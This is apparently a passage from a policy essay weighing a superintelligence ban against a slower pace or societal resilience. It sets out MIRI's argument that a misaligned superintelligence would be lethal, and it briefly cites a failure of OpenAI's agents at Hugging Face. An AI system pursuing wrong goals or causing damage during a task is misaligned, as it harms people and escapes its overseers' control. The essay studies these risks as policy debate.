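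Campaigners for a ban reject the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the winner dies along with the loser, so each side would rather stop as long as it trusts the other to stop. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, writes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building such a system. That holds only for governments that believe the danger is great. A president who put the chance of losing control at 2% might accept the risk in return for a lasting military advantage, while one who put it at 50% would not. Scientific agreement on the risk would therefore do more for a treaty than assurances of good faith.

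Competition with China is a strong argument against a long American pause without an agreement, since Scher and colleagues expect that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. It is a weak argument against incident reports, outside audits or a few weeks of testing.

### Prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied superintelligence for more than two decades, thinks most proposed rules are far too mild. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter of 2023 because, he wrote in TIME, it asked for "too little to solve it". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the reasoning:

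1. Progress will not stop at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human player in three days.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. With present methods, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

MIRI concludes that human extinction is "the expected outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. Anyone who accepts this would consider only a ban adequate. They would see little point in licensing, because no applicant could honestly qualify, or in cost-benefit analysis, because extinction would be very likely.

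Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, adds that a ban is possible now, while governments can monitor chips and large data centres, but may become impossible once better technology makes superintelligence development small enough to hide. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement, with export controls and sanctions against anyone outside it. A commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI proposes that Britain go first.

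Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building one. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he expects that a ban with an exception for safe systems would lead to a single approved project. Governments, which already have armies and police, would then control the most powerful technology ever made, and Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Supporters of a ban can reply that no approved project is needed, because researchers could study weaker systems until they had a convincing theory of safety. But they might never find one, which would make the ban permanent.

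The conclusion also depends on all four steps being true. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before, the conclusion has a 66% chance. At 60% each, it has a 13% chance. Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk of extinction much lower than either figure. A 13% risk would still justify drastic measures, but someone who accepts that estimate might prefer a long delay to a ban.

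Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, have proposed stretching the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", because they fear it could otherwise take a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A slower pace would keep most of the benefits and give governments time to respond to what they learn, but it would need nearly as much international enforcement as a ban.

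### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that governments should make society better able to withstand harm and mostly leave the models alone. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think each of these features raises the standard of justification a government should meet.

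They object most to "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that the methods for building AI, unlike enriched uranium, are already widespread, and that the best public models are only months behind the frontier. A single leak or a cheaper way of training would undo the policy, and society would be unprepared. Governments would then have to keep adding restrictions on open-weight models, online access and perhaps researchers' travel.

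Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative has precedents in computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download for free have found software flaws on a scale no person can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders know their own systems better. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, which have few security staff. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. An attacker needs materials whether the instructions come from a chatbot or a textbook, so these measures would be useful even if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

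Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such work requires many agencies to cooperate and legislatures to fund it, which the US government does badly. An order to one company is much quicker. The slowness is a practical weakness because a model can reach attackers on the day of its release, while a hospital may take months to repair its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders some of that time.

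The case for resilience is least convincing for loss of control, because society can learn only from disasters it survives. *AI as Normal Technology* answers that companies will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early. The failure of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face fits this argument in that the damage was limited, but a more capable system's first failure could be much worse.

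Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that people in the two camps largely share near-term priorities, despite their different conclusions. Almost everyone in this debate would support transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and DNA screening, which make sense whether the risk of extinction is 0.01% or 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI and ControlAI about open-weight models, and compromise cannot settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that publishing weights makes defensive tools more widely available and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, although they concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. For MIRI and ControlAI, publication could irreversibly spread the means of causing human extinction. By Collingridge's standard, a temporary restriction is the safer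 mistake, because a developer can still publish the weights later but nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the restriction would stay temporary. The US government's fight against encryption lasted for most of the 1990s, and each new generation of AI models would give officials another reason to extend their controls.
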